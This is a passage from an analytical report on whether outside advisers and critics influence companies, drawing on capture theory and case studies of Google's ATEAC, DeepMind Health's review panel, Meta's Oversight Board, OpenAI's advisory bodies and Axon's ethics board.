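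Stigler's account applies less well to critics, because it starts from the state's power to compel, which makes a regulator worth capturing. A critic cannot keep a competitor out of the market or fix a price, so a company that wins one over mainly gains approval, information and less criticism. The harm also differs, because people can read a captured regulator's bad rule and challenge it in court, but they cannot challenge an objection that a captured critic kept quiet about.

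Regulators also have a legal mandate that others can judge them against. Critics have no such duty to the public, and they may change their minds for good reasons, including what they learn inside the company. Carpenter and Moss's test would therefore have to compare what a critic says with what the critic would have said without the relationship. A researcher could compare the public statements of critics who joined a company's board with those of similar critics who turned down an invitation. Even this comparison would be inconclusive, because critics who accept may already have been softening their views.

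Officials must follow rules on gifts, disclosing meetings, and taking jobs in the industry they oversaw. Few of these rules apply to professors or campaigners, so critics have less protection against capture than regulators do. But critics can keep criticizing after they resign, while officials lose the powers of their office.

### Adding a third party

The usual defences against capture keep regulators and companies at a distance. An agency can limit its officials' discretion, rotate them between posts, or oversee several industries at once. Ayres and Braithwaite's *Tripartism* (1991) points out that repeated dealings between the same people make capture easier but also make cooperation possible. Officials who are constantly rotated cannot build trust with a company that deserves it.

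*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes keeping the close relationship between regulator and company but adding a third party, a public-interest group such as a consumer or environmental organisation. Under the full proposal, the group would see the same information as the regulator, join its negotiations with the company, and have the same right to sue the company. A developer that appoints its own critics can offer them information and a place in negotiations, but the right to sue comes from law, so the company can't withdraw it if the critics become a nuisance.

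They also reached the surprising conclusion that some capture is desirable. In their model, a captured regulator gives some weight to the company's payoff as well as its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company first chooses whether to comply or cheat, and the regulator then chooses whether to be lenient or harsh. If the company complies, leniency gives each side a payoff of 4, while harshness gives the regulator 5 and the company 0. If the company cheats, leniency gives the regulator 0 and the company 5, while harshness gives each side 2.

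If the regulator gives its own payoff a weight of 0.7 and the company's a weight of 0.3, leniency towards a complying company is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 4 = 4 and harshness is worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.5, so the regulator is lenient. If the company cheats, harshness is worth 2 and leniency 1.5, so the regulator punishes it. The table compares this with weights of 0 and 0.5 on the company's payoff.

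| Weight on the company's payoff | Regulator's response to compliance | Regulator's response to cheating | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Harsh | Harsh | Cheats |
| 0.3 | Lenient | Harsh | Complies |
| 0.5 | Lenient | Lenient | Cheats |

An AI company gains nothing by being careful if its critic condemns every release or has grown so friendly that they approve every one. A critic with some sympathy for the developer's position may do more good than one with none.

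A company might also capture the public-interest group. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that rival groups should be able to challenge for its place, so that a group that becomes too lenient risks being exposed or replaced. A group can have some influence even when it doesn't take its seat. One of them worked at the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations in the early 1980s, when it had enough people for only about 50 of the committees that wrote product standards. It sometimes declined a seat "for the time being" but asked for the drafts and minutes. By this insider's account, the standards body was likely to warn the federation of anything important, because the federation would probably find out later and make trouble.

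Ayres and Braithwaite described their case, apart from such anecdotes, as "purely theoretical" and called on others to find out where it holds. A critique, *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, argues that they underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence and that their proposals are unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare better.

### Capture in American AI policy

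*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) applied capture theory to the AI industry. In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with AI policy experts, asking which channels of industry influence mattered most in US policy on general-purpose AI (systems that can do many different tasks). Two interviews were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of those in Europe.

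| Channel | Interviews naming it (of 17) | Examples that interviewees gave |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Arguing that regulation would cost the United States an "arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding laboratories, and supplying computing power that universities lack |
| Managing information | 9 | Saying less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
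| Status | 7 | Dismissing outside experts as outdated, and promoting "builders" as the people who understand AI |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Interviewees mentioned advisory boards when discussing academic capture. They explained that a company doesn't need to change anyone's mind, because it can find academics who sincerely agree with it and raise their profile with a seat on a board, an endowed professorship or a university partnership. The academics remain independent, but the company has changed which independent voices people hear. A company could therefore tilt public debate by choosing which of its critics to invite, even if it never pressured any of them.

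One interviewee described asking a small circle of people at an AI fairness conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with the AI laboratory DeepMind. A large percentage had. The story illustrates how common industry ties are among critics, but it is poor evidence that ties silence people, since these people were still very critical.

A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with an army about its own statistics. If an AI developer similarly draws critics who test its model into a long discussion of how to measure a fault, they may never get to ask whether the developer should release the model.

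Agenda-setting has the highest count by a comfortable margin, but the answers partly reflect a table of possible channels that Wei and colleagues showed interviewees before asking which ones mattered. The sample was not random, and the researchers approached nobody who was then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. A count of 15 means that somebody considered the channel important in 15 interviews. It does not measure how often companies used the channel or whether it worked. The researchers also looked for harmful influence and left aside influence that might benefit the public.

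Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured. Stigler emphasised industries that use regulation to shut out competitors, whereas most of these experts worried mainly that companies would obtain weak rules or none. A respected critic could help a company with that aim, because the critic's presence suggests that voluntary arrangements are working.

### Do outsiders change companies?

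Research on other industries has instead looked for outsiders' influence on companies. Much of it concerns multi-stakeholder initiatives, in which companies and campaign groups, sometimes with governments, jointly set voluntary standards for things like timber, palm oil or clothing factories. The non-profit MSI Integrity reviewed 40 international initiatives in *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), after a decade of research. It concluded that they were not effective at holding companies to account, protecting people from abuses or getting victims a remedy. The workers and communities whose rights were at stake seldom sat on the governing bodies. MSI Integrity did find the initiatives useful for learning, dialogue and building trust.

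This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that giving critics a formal role improves companies' conduct, and the initiatives had far more formal rules and procedures than most companies' boards of critics. But the review mainly examined how the initiatives worked as institutions. It did not compare abuses at member companies with abuses at similar companies that stayed out, so it can't show how much worse the members would have behaved without the initiatives.

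Mary-Hunter McDonnell, Brayden King and Sarah Soule reached a more hopeful result in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (2015). They followed 300 large companies from 1993 to 2009, recording when activists attacked each company and when it adopted structures for managing social issues, such as a board committee on social responsibility or regular public reports. Companies that activists targeted repeatedly tended to adopt these structures in self-defence. After adopting them, the companies became readier to engage with activists who challenged them instead of resisting. The researchers think this happened because the structures strengthened independent monitors and made the companies more accountable, although managers had mainly wanted protection.

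The two findings are compatible, because a company can become more willing to deal with its challengers without treating anyone better. MSI Integrity asked whether vulnerable people ended up safer, while McDonnell and her colleagues asked whether companies became more receptive to their challengers. The second study's long time span helps establish that the structures came before the receptivity, but a change in managers' attitudes could have produced both. Outsiders also repeatedly attacked the companies it covered, so it gives an adviser little reason to expect the same result at a company that faces no such pressure.

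Activists and companies also have to answer to their own audiences, and Odziemkowska's *Frenemies* (2022) examines how the two sides can collaborate when those audiences oppose it on ideological grounds. For instance, a campaign group's donors may see a partnership with an AI developer as selling out, and the developer's investors may see it as surrender. Keeping the work quiet protects both sides from their audiences but deprives the company of most of the legitimacy it might have gained. A critic could instead keep attacking the company in public while working with it, which should reassure donors, though the company would have to tolerate the attacks.

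### How a body created for show can acquire force

Sociologists have a well-developed account of why companies set up structures that do so little. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt the departments, policies and procedures society expects of them because doing so brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not it helps with the work. When the expected structure would get in the way of daily work, managers decouple the two by stating goals vaguely, avoiding close inspection, and relying on everyone to assume that others are acting in good faith.

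This can happen without anyone planning to deceive. An AI company might sincerely set up a board to advise on "responsible innovation" and appoint excellent people, but never send them the launch schedule because the product teams are busy and nobody is responsible for sending it. The board would hold thoughtful meetings, but the company would release its products as before.

Decoupling is not always stable. Some people who join a ceremonial body take its stated purpose seriously and start asking for documents. Journalists and employees can quote the company's promises back at it. If the body publishes reports, even bland ones, outsiders can compare them from year to year and see what has been dropped. The companies that McDonnell and her colleagues studied seem to have gone through something like this.

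The railroad commission in Olney's letter is a more dramatic case. He valued it in 1892 because it supervised the railroads almost in name only, but in 1906 Congress passed the Hepburn Act, which gave it power to set maximum railroad rates. Congress and public anger at the railroads drove the change, but reformers could build on an existing commission with staff and years of records. An AI company's advisory board might similarly become the natural place for a power that a legislature or court later demanded. But unlike the railroads, which could not abolish the commission in the meantime, a company can usually dissolve its own board.

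### Conditions that should matter

The most consistent prediction from this research is that critics gain influence when they can put pressure on a company without being invited in. The Tennessee colleges had political allies, the activists studied by McDonnell and her colleagues could start another campaign, and the public-interest groups in Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal would be able to go to court. Critics who have only the seat a company gives them can expect to be given work and treated politely, but to have little influence.

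Kwak argues that people rely most on identity, status and relationships when a question is complex and they have little capacity to examine it for themselves. Many questions in AI safety are like this. A relationship with a company therefore probably sways a critic more when they judge whether its technical safeguards are adequate than when they judge whether it broke a plain promise. Independent technical help and regular contact with other critics who have no relationship with the company would reduce this risk.

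Influence depends partly on stamina. Broad coalitions took part in the congressional fight over American financial reform in 2009 and 2010, but agencies then held hundreds of meetings while writing the detailed rules. The head of one agency said early in 2011 that probably more than 90% of its 475 meetings in the previous five months had been with larger institutions or corporations. Volunteers who meet an AI company four times a year will likewise be absent when it makes most of its decisions, so paid time and staff may increase their influence more than a grander title would.

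Some of these conditions conflict. Critics need long contact with a company to understand it, but that contact also makes them fond of the people there. A company also has reason to prefer critics who have no power over it, so it may be least inclined to invite those with the best chance of influencing it.

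## What powers do AI companies give outside advisers?

A company that sets up an outside body usually writes the terms itself, so the terms show how much control the company was willing to give up before any dispute began.

### Google's council of 2019

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to supply the Pentagon with AI for analysing drone images. Google said it would not renew the contract and published AI principles. Kowitt (2019), in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with 'Anti-LGBTQ' Views Off A.I. Council*, attributes Google's decision to create an outside council partly to that protest.

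Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) on 26 March 2019. Walker (2019) wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would consider hard questions that arose under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition, and offer "diverse perspectives to inform our work". Its eight members would meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. Walker did not promise them access to documents or say what Google would do with their advice. The positions were unpaid, according to AI Business' *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week*.

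Five members were academics: the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah and the language-processing researcher De Kai. The others were William Burns, a retired diplomat; Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

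Gibbens's appointment reopened the argument about military work, but James drew most of the anger. On 1 April, employees published a letter calling her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and demanding her removal. They argued that AI systems often fail the groups she had campaigned against, and that Google should put those groups at the center of its decisions. By that evening, 855 employees had signed, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). The total eventually reached 2,476.

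Acquisti had already withdrawn on 30 March, writing that he did not believe the council was "the right forum" for his work on fairness and inclusion. He declined to explain further.

Bryson stayed, and in tweets quoted in The Register's *Google plonks right-wing think tanker and defence drone mogul*, she said her knowledge would be more useful to Google than her name, though she doubted she could "secure anything against a $1T company". She also said Google had told her it needed diversity "to be convincing to society broadly", including to Republicans. This is second-hand but fairly direct evidence that Google chose some members partly for the audiences they might persuade. Letterie and Swank's model of adviser selection has only one sceptical audience, but Google had at least two, and an appointment that might have reassured conservatives infuriated its own staff.

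Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment". Bryson (2019) wrote in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* that members were to spend a whole day of their first meeting testing a draft policy on face recognition. By her account, Google had looked for forceful critics who would also listen, and never meant to give the council executive control. She thought people would be less safe without it.

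The council had no influence on Google's products. The employees who demanded James's removal did change a decision, although Google went further than they asked and abolished the council. Google reversed itself so quickly that other explanations for the change are unlikely. Unlike the council's members, the employees already had some power over Google, because it needed their work.

In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, a dozen experts explained what they thought had gone wrong. Sam Gregory, of the human rights group Witness, wanted a body with the authority to refuse projects. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist, doubted that four meetings a year could change product development. They disagree with Bryson mostly about the council's purpose. Outsiders without a veto can find flaws in a draft policy, but they can't be expected to restrain a company.

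### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind, the British AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had already given a group of outsiders much better terms. When it launched a health unit in February 2016, it also announced a panel of nine independent reviewers. Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, chose them himself. He said he had not known any of them beforehand and wanted people "who could be angry and critical".

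Members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel signed no non-disclosure agreement and could speak to the press whenever they wished, according to the panel's first report (2017). They elected their own chair, set their own agenda and hired experts without asking DeepMind. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report. They were unpaid, but DeepMind gave them a budget of £50,000 for staff and outside experts, and increased it when they spent £59,315.

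Most of their early work concerned Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to signs of acute kidney injury. The Royal Free hospital trust in London had given DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients to test the app. The UK's privacy regulator ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken data protection law. The panel's first report came out the same week, and the privacy campaign group medConfidential complained that it answered "none of the obvious questions" about the unlawful copying.

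There were also doubts about how well the reviewers understood the technology. Quartz reported that one of them told journalists Streams used a "different kind" of AI, but the panel's own report said the app did not use machine learning. The budget for experts mattered partly because reviewers gain little from generous access if they can't interpret what they see.

DeepMind seems to have followed some of the experts' advice. In 2017, ergonomics consultants hired by the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel recommended that the Streams app warn clinicians when their phone lost its signal. The panel (2018) later reported that DeepMind had developed such an alert, and counted it among the company's responses to the recommendations. DeepMind might have added the alert anyway after testing the app with clinicians, but this is reasonably good evidence that the advice influenced a detail of the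 app.

There is weaker evidence that the panel influenced DeepMind on larger matters. The panel asked DeepMind to publish its future contracts with public bodies, and DeepMind then posted its agreements with hospitals in Taunton and Yeovil on its website. But DeepMind said it had "continued to suggest" publication to its partners, so it may not have needed persuading. It also greatly expanded its work with patients, which the panel had called for, but the regulator's ruling and the bad press gave it other reasons to do so. When the panel asked it to consider how hospitals might use Streams to judge staff performance, DeepMind replied that it had not designed the app for that.

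DeepMind Health had promised more than the law required. In their second report, in June 2018, the reviewers asked whether a new chief executive or Alphabet, Google's parent company, could cancel those promises, and urged DeepMind to find ways to prevent that. They also wanted it to explain how it would make money and what data could ever pass to the rest of Alphabet.

The panel's own terms changed that year. Reviewers would receive £6,157 a year. They had proposed payment because the unpaid workload was unsustainable, and had wanted a more independent method of appointment to go with it. Instead, the chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate candidates, and a DeepMind executive would make the final decision. Reviewers also agreed to give at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside their annual review, a modest restriction that threatened their independence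 less than the company's control over paid appointments.

On 13 November 2018, Hassabis, Suleyman and King announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. The panel would close. According to a Financial Times report reprinted in BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*, a spokesperson said the panel had overseen DeepMind Health as a British entity and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for a global effort. The panel's former chair, Julian Huppert, was confident that patient data would remain under the hospitals' control. Julia Powles, a legal researcher and longstanding critic of the project, said the move proved that DeepMind's promises had been meaningless without a contract behind them.

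No public evidence shows that the panel's criticism caused its closure. The company's explanation is plausible, since the unit the panel reviewed was moving, but Google could have given the reviewers a new brief. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* reports that Google did discuss restructuring the panel, and relays a report that members had questioned their access to information and the power of their recommendations. The reviewers could not stop the transfer or save their panel, but they had been free to publish, so anyone could see that they had warned about this kind of change five months before it happened.

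### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, now Meta, went further and agreed to treat an outside body's rulings as binding on one type of decision. Its Oversight Board reviews whether the company was right to remove an individual post or leave it up. Meta also applies the board's rulings to identical posts in a similar context when it considers this feasible.

Facebook kept less control over appointments to its Oversight Board than Google or DeepMind did over theirs. Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) explains that the company would pick a few initial members, who would help choose others. The board would then take the lead in selecting its members, and a trust would formally appoint them. Meta funds the trust several years in advance, so it can't respond to an unwelcome ruling by immediately cutting off members' pay. Members reportedly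 earn six-figure sums for part-time work.

The Oversight Board's remit is narrow, however. Under its bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), its purpose is to decide "important pieces of content" and advise on Meta's content policies. It has no authority to stop Meta from releasing an AI model. Even on content policy, its recommendations are not binding, though Meta has promised to respond publicly to each one within 30 days.

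The influence of Meta's Oversight Board is unusually easy to demonstrate. When the board overturns a decision, it publishes a dated ruling, and Meta has to reverse what it did. The board also publishes summary decisions for cases in which Meta changed its mind after the board selected the post for review. In these cases, the prospect of a ruling was apparently enough to make Meta reconsider. But each reversal directly affects only one post and its close copies, while the board's reputation for independence could reassure people about parts of Meta's business that the board has no power over.

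The table compares the terms of the three bodies.

| Term | Google's council | DeepMind Health's reviewers | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Google | Suleyman at first; from 2018, a DeepMind executive had the final say | Company chose the first few; the board now leads and a trust appoints |
| Pay | None | None at first; £6,157 a year agreed in 2018 | Reportedly six figures |
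| Agenda | Questions arising under Google's AI principles | Whatever the reviewers chose | Posts the board selects, and Meta's content policies |
| Access to information | No right announced | "Almost unfettered", by the panel's first account | The board can ask Meta for information about a case |
| Publication | Google planned to publish a summary | Free; five working days' notice for some material from 2018 | The board publishes its decisions and reasons |
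| Effect of advice | To "inform" Google's work | Not binding | Binding on posts; a public reply on policy |

### OpenAI's nonprofit commission

In April 2025, OpenAI appointed a temporary commission on charity. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business at the time, and the company wanted to end that control and turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It needed approval from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who oversees charitable assets in the state. It also had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to secure all of a $40 billion investment.

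A group of nonprofits and labour organisations petitioned Bonta to block the plan. About a week later, OpenAI named its commissioners (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit*). They were the labour leader Dolores Huerta; Monica Lozano, an education philanthropist and Apple board member; Robert Ross, a former head of a large Californian health foundation; and Jack Oliver, an attorney who helped lead the anti-poverty campaign ONE. Daniel Zingale, a veteran of California state government, coordinated their work. The commissioners had 90 days to produce a preliminary report on how OpenAI's philanthropy could serve communities, with a focus on California.

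Goldman thought the timing suggested that OpenAI wanted to shore up its credibility. The membership fits that view, since opposition from a labour leader and foundation executives might have worried Bonta, though a company planning charitable work in California would have good reason to consult them anyway. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem* raised the stronger objection that the commission's brief left out who would control OpenAI's most advanced systems, so OpenAI could have adopted every recommendation on philanthropy without giving the petitioners what they wanted.

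In May 2025, before the commission had reported, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The company said it had listened to civic leaders and held talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. On the public evidence, the commission deserves little credit for this decision, because control was outside its brief and the attorneys general had legal powers over the restructuring.

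The commission published its report in July. OpenAI then announced an initial $50 million fund for nonprofits and community organisations, which it presented as a response to the commission's work. The commission may well have affected when OpenAI gave money and to whom, but it probably did not persuade the company to give, because OpenAI had already promised to fund communities when it named the commission's members. The fund was only about 0.125 per cent of the $40 billion investment.

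### Testing the design choices

Research on AI ethics boards divides the choices companies face into five groups: a board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making, and resources. The four cases support some of that research's advice.

One recommendation is to choose the first members very carefully, ideally through a special committee, because bad choices can destroy a board, as they did Google's council. Its members seem to have learned late who their colleagues would be, so they had little chance to warn Google. But Suleyman chose his reviewers just as informally, and that panel worked for more than two years. How members are chosen may matter less than whether the people whose support the company needs can accept them.

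Researchers also expect external boards to be more independent than internal ones, and a more credible commitment. But a board of outsiders isn't independent if the company can dissolve it at will. All four bodies consisted of outsiders, though only Meta's had a separate legal existence and its own money. Google ended its council by adding a note to the blog post that had announced it.

Advisers benefit from having money they can spend as they like. DeepMind's reviewers, for example, owed their most concrete success to consultants they had hired. The effect of paying the advisers themselves is harder to assess. Axon, which makes Tasers, paid members of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. Such payments help people without a generous employer afford to do the work, but members may be reluctant to offend whoever renews their appointment.

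Responsibilities mattered most at OpenAI, whose commission had no say in the main dispute.

Researchers recommend that companies remove a board member only for a special reason and by a special majority. This rule would not have helped at Google or DeepMind, where the company ended the whole body at once. A board's terms should therefore also say who can close it and how much notice they must give. Six months' notice and a guaranteed final report would be a small burden on a company, and the notice would have given Google's council time to meet.

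### Why companies keep advice non-binding

One reason companies don't let outsiders make their decisions is that directors have a legal duty to act in the company's interest, and they may hesitate to hand important decisions to people who don't share that duty. But companies routinely limit their own freedom by contract, as Meta did with the Oversight Board. If a company broke such a contract, a court would typically make it pay compensation instead of forcing it to comply.

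Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used company law to make a stronger commitment. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect and remove some of the company's directors, and this portion is due to grow to a majority of the board. The trustees have to balance the public interest against stockholders' financial interests. Rights attached to shares are typically enforceable, so the trustees have real power over who runs Anthropic, but the shares do not let them veto a particular model.

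Speed is a better reason, at least for product decisions. A board that meets four times a year could hold up a release for months if the company needed its consent. Meta's board has an expedited procedure for urgent cases, but a post can be easier to judge quickly than the safety of a new AI model. A company that wanted binding advice on releases would need advisers who could work nearly full-time, and they are hard to find.

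Confidentiality is a weaker reason. Companies understandably worry about showing trade secrets or security flaws to outsiders, and Suleyman admitted that DeepMind's lawyers took some convincing to give up non-disclosure agreements. This worry may justify limiting what advisers can see or publish, but it does little to justify ignoring their conclusions, because a body could examine secret evidence and still make a binding decision.

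Facebook (2020) gave a different reason for not binding itself to the board's policy recommendations. Some would involve complex changes, so the company wanted to analyse them and consult other people first. This is sensible, since a panel that has studied one post may not foresee how a new rule would affect millions of others. It is a good argument for taking time over a recommendation and giving a reasoned reply, which is roughly what Facebook promised.

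Other leading developers have mostly relied on internal bodies or on outsiders who only advise. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council is an internal committee that can recommend against developing or releasing a model. Microsoft's Aether Committee is also internal and advises the company's leaders on AI. Employees can find out what a company is doing more easily than outsiders can, but management can dismiss them or close their committee. OpenAI has an advisory council on well-being made up of outsiders.

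Giving advisers binding powers could also lead companies to choose milder critics, since few would let a harsh critic veto their products. Meta partly avoided this problem by letting its Oversight Board take the lead in choosing later members, and it limited its own risk by making the board's decisions binding only on individual posts.

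## What happens when an advisory board says no?

A company can go ahead despite objections from a board that can only advise. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, announced a Taser-armed drone a few weeks after its ethics board voted against even a small trial of one. OpenAI told its council on well-being that it would let ChatGPT write erotica for adults, although every member objected. Both companies later backed down. The advisers' protest probably caused Axon's reversal, but a similar effect is much harder to show for OpenAI.

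### Axon and face recognition

Axon set up its AI Ethics Board in 2018. The members included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University, chaired it for a time. In 2019, Axon announced that it would not put face recognition on its body cameras. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* attributes this decision to the board's work and to concern that Axon could not introduce the technology responsibly. Axon also withdrew a new tool for collecting data from social media after the board objected to it.

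This is fairly good evidence that the board influenced Axon, since the decision the company announced and the reason it gave both matched the board's advice. But San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition the same year, so Axon may have expected trouble selling the feature anyway. Axon was also giving up something its cameras did not yet do, which is easier than withdrawing a product that customers already pay for.

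### The Taser drone

Axon first raised the idea of an armed drone with the board more than a year before the dispute became public. It proposed that police use the drone where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. Members worried that police would misuse it, that it would lead officers to use force more often, and that the harm would fall mostly on communities already heavily policed. In spring 2022, they voted 8 to 4 to recommend against a limited pilot. They knew Axon might run one anyway, so they also set out the controls a pilot would need, and they began work on a public report.

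On 24 May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to install in schools and other public places, and cameras that would stream live video. The board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings, and for years it had warned Axon against constant real-time surveillance. Friedman told The Markup that he "begged" Smith not to go public without the consultation that the board's operating principles required.

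The board then criticized the plan publicly, which it rarely did. That week, Smith told the Associated Press that he was pressing ahead. On 6 June, nine members announced their resignations, and Axon paused the project the same day, as MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reports.

### What the resignations added

By then the board had objected in a private vote, in private pleas and in a public rebuke, and Axon had not given way. It announced the pause on the day members resigned. Smith's statement complained that members had withdrawn before Axon could address their technical questions, so he knew about the resignations when he issued it.

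Smith did not attribute the pause to the resignations. He said that he had announced the drone to "initiate a conversation", and that the discussion that followed had given Axon a deeper appreciation of the issues. Many other people had also criticized the plan, and the pause came only four days after the announcement, so the public reaction might have forced him to retreat within another week or two anyway. The resignations were still the most likely trigger, because nothing else reported that day would explain such a sudden change.

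Axon could ignore the vote without consequence because hardly anyone outside the company and its board knew about it. The public rebuke was more awkward, but Smith could present it as part of the debate he had wanted to start. That became harder after most of the board members he was supposed to be debating with had left.

The people who left were also difficult to dismiss as habitual opponents. They had worked with Axon for up to four years and had stayed when it rejected their advice on earlier occasions. At least one of the nine had not even voted against the pilot, since only eight members did. If the board had 12 members, as The Markup reports, that person must have voted for it. The count in Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) is 13, which would leave room for someone who did not vote. (Friedman founded the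 Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school.)

Members who had not opposed the pilot still had reason to resign, because the new plan was far more sweeping and Axon had broken a promise. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine wrote that they had joined "understanding that we are advisory only". They objected to Axon rushing ahead with armed drones and surveillance, and bypassing its commitment to consult them. The broken promise probably helped them to leave together, because members who disagreed about the pilot could agree that Axon should have consulted them. The public can also judge a broken promise more easily than the safety of an armed drone.

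Axon paid its board members, and nine of them still resigned. One case isn't enough to tell whether payment makes advisers timid, but it shows that a modest fee doesn't always keep people on a board they have lost faith in.

Friedman said that even on Axon's own best timeline, the company would not have a product for a couple of years, so pausing work in June 2022 put no immediate sales at risk. The case is good evidence that a mass resignation can make a company retreat in public, but weaker evidence of whether one could stop a product that was ready to ship.

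### Axon without its board

Axon announced a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council in September 2022, three months after the resignations. Its members are academics and community leaders who advise on "a limited number of products per year". Axon calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it. When The Markup investigated a year later, it found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles. It also found that Axon appeared to have removed the old board's recommendations and reports from its website.

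In January 2023, the former members published a report that called for accuracy and safety standards for Taser drones, approval by local lawmakers before police could use them, and a human decision each time a drone used force. Legislators or police departments could impose some of these requirements whether or not Axon agreed. Ryan Calo, one of the nine, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop" because companies can so easily override ethics.

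Axon had not given up on the drone. In April 2023, it described "less-lethal robotic payloads" as a long-term opportunity, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and unmanned ground vehicles. The purchase doesn't prove that Axon had revived its school drone project, since police also use drones to look inside buildings. But a spokesperson confirmed that September that Axon was still exploring a Taser drone in its research and development, and had none for sale.

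By Friedman's estimate, Axon would not have had a product by September 2023 even without the resignations, so the lack of one then does not show that the resignations succeeded.

A shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, also pointed out that Axon had not sought meaningful input from its ethics board before the announcement, and asked other shareholders to vote to end the development of Taser drones. Axon replied that it estimated police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal shootings it had analysed. It did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it.

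The 2019 decision on face recognition lasted about three years longer than the board. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras that checked faces against a watch list. Axon described the trial as research, not a product launch. The company may believe the technology has improved enough to answer the board's concern, but the people who raised it were no longer there to judge whether it had.

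The nine board members who resigned had written that their seats gave them "an unparalleled view" of what companies in the industry were thinking of making, which let them warn legislators and the public early. They gave up that view in return for a pause. They may have been right to resign, since Axon had already ignored them on the most important question they faced, but people outside Axon now know less about its plans.

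### OpenAI's council and "adult mode"

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. Its eight members were mostly researchers in psychology, child development or people's use of technology. They also included Robert Ross, who had served on OpenAI's nonprofit commission earlier that year. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings, and added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". It did not promise to consult the council before a launch or mention any right for members to publish their advice.

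OpenAI had already consulted many of the members informally. It says individual members helped it decide which parental controls to build first and shaped the tone of the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress. The claim is plausible, and the influence it describes resembles the influence DeepMind Health's reviewers had on the details of a hospital app.

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" from December (404 Media, *ChatGPT's Hail Mary*). He wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues that had made it cautious. Altman had not warned his staff about the post. The council had held its first session only the week before, and there is no public sign that OpenAI had asked its members about erotica. Altman defended the plan that week against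 a wave of criticism (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*).

OpenAI missed its December date for the feature it called "adult mode" and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In January, it briefed the council on the feature. The members objected unanimously, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access them. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company told the council that it still intended to go ahead.

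In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch again. A spokesperson quoted by Android Authority (2026) said the company wanted to focus on "work that is a higher priority for more users". OpenAI still planned to release the feature. The Journal revealed the council's objection in mid-March. Tangermann reported in *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"* that OpenAI was then hoping to launch in about a month. Less than two weeks later, the company shelved adult mode indefinitely.

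### Why did OpenAI change course?

The Financial Times broke the news and found several reasons for the decision. The table draws on the Journal's findings about the council and the age checks, and on two accounts of the Financial Times's reporting, The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) and Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*.

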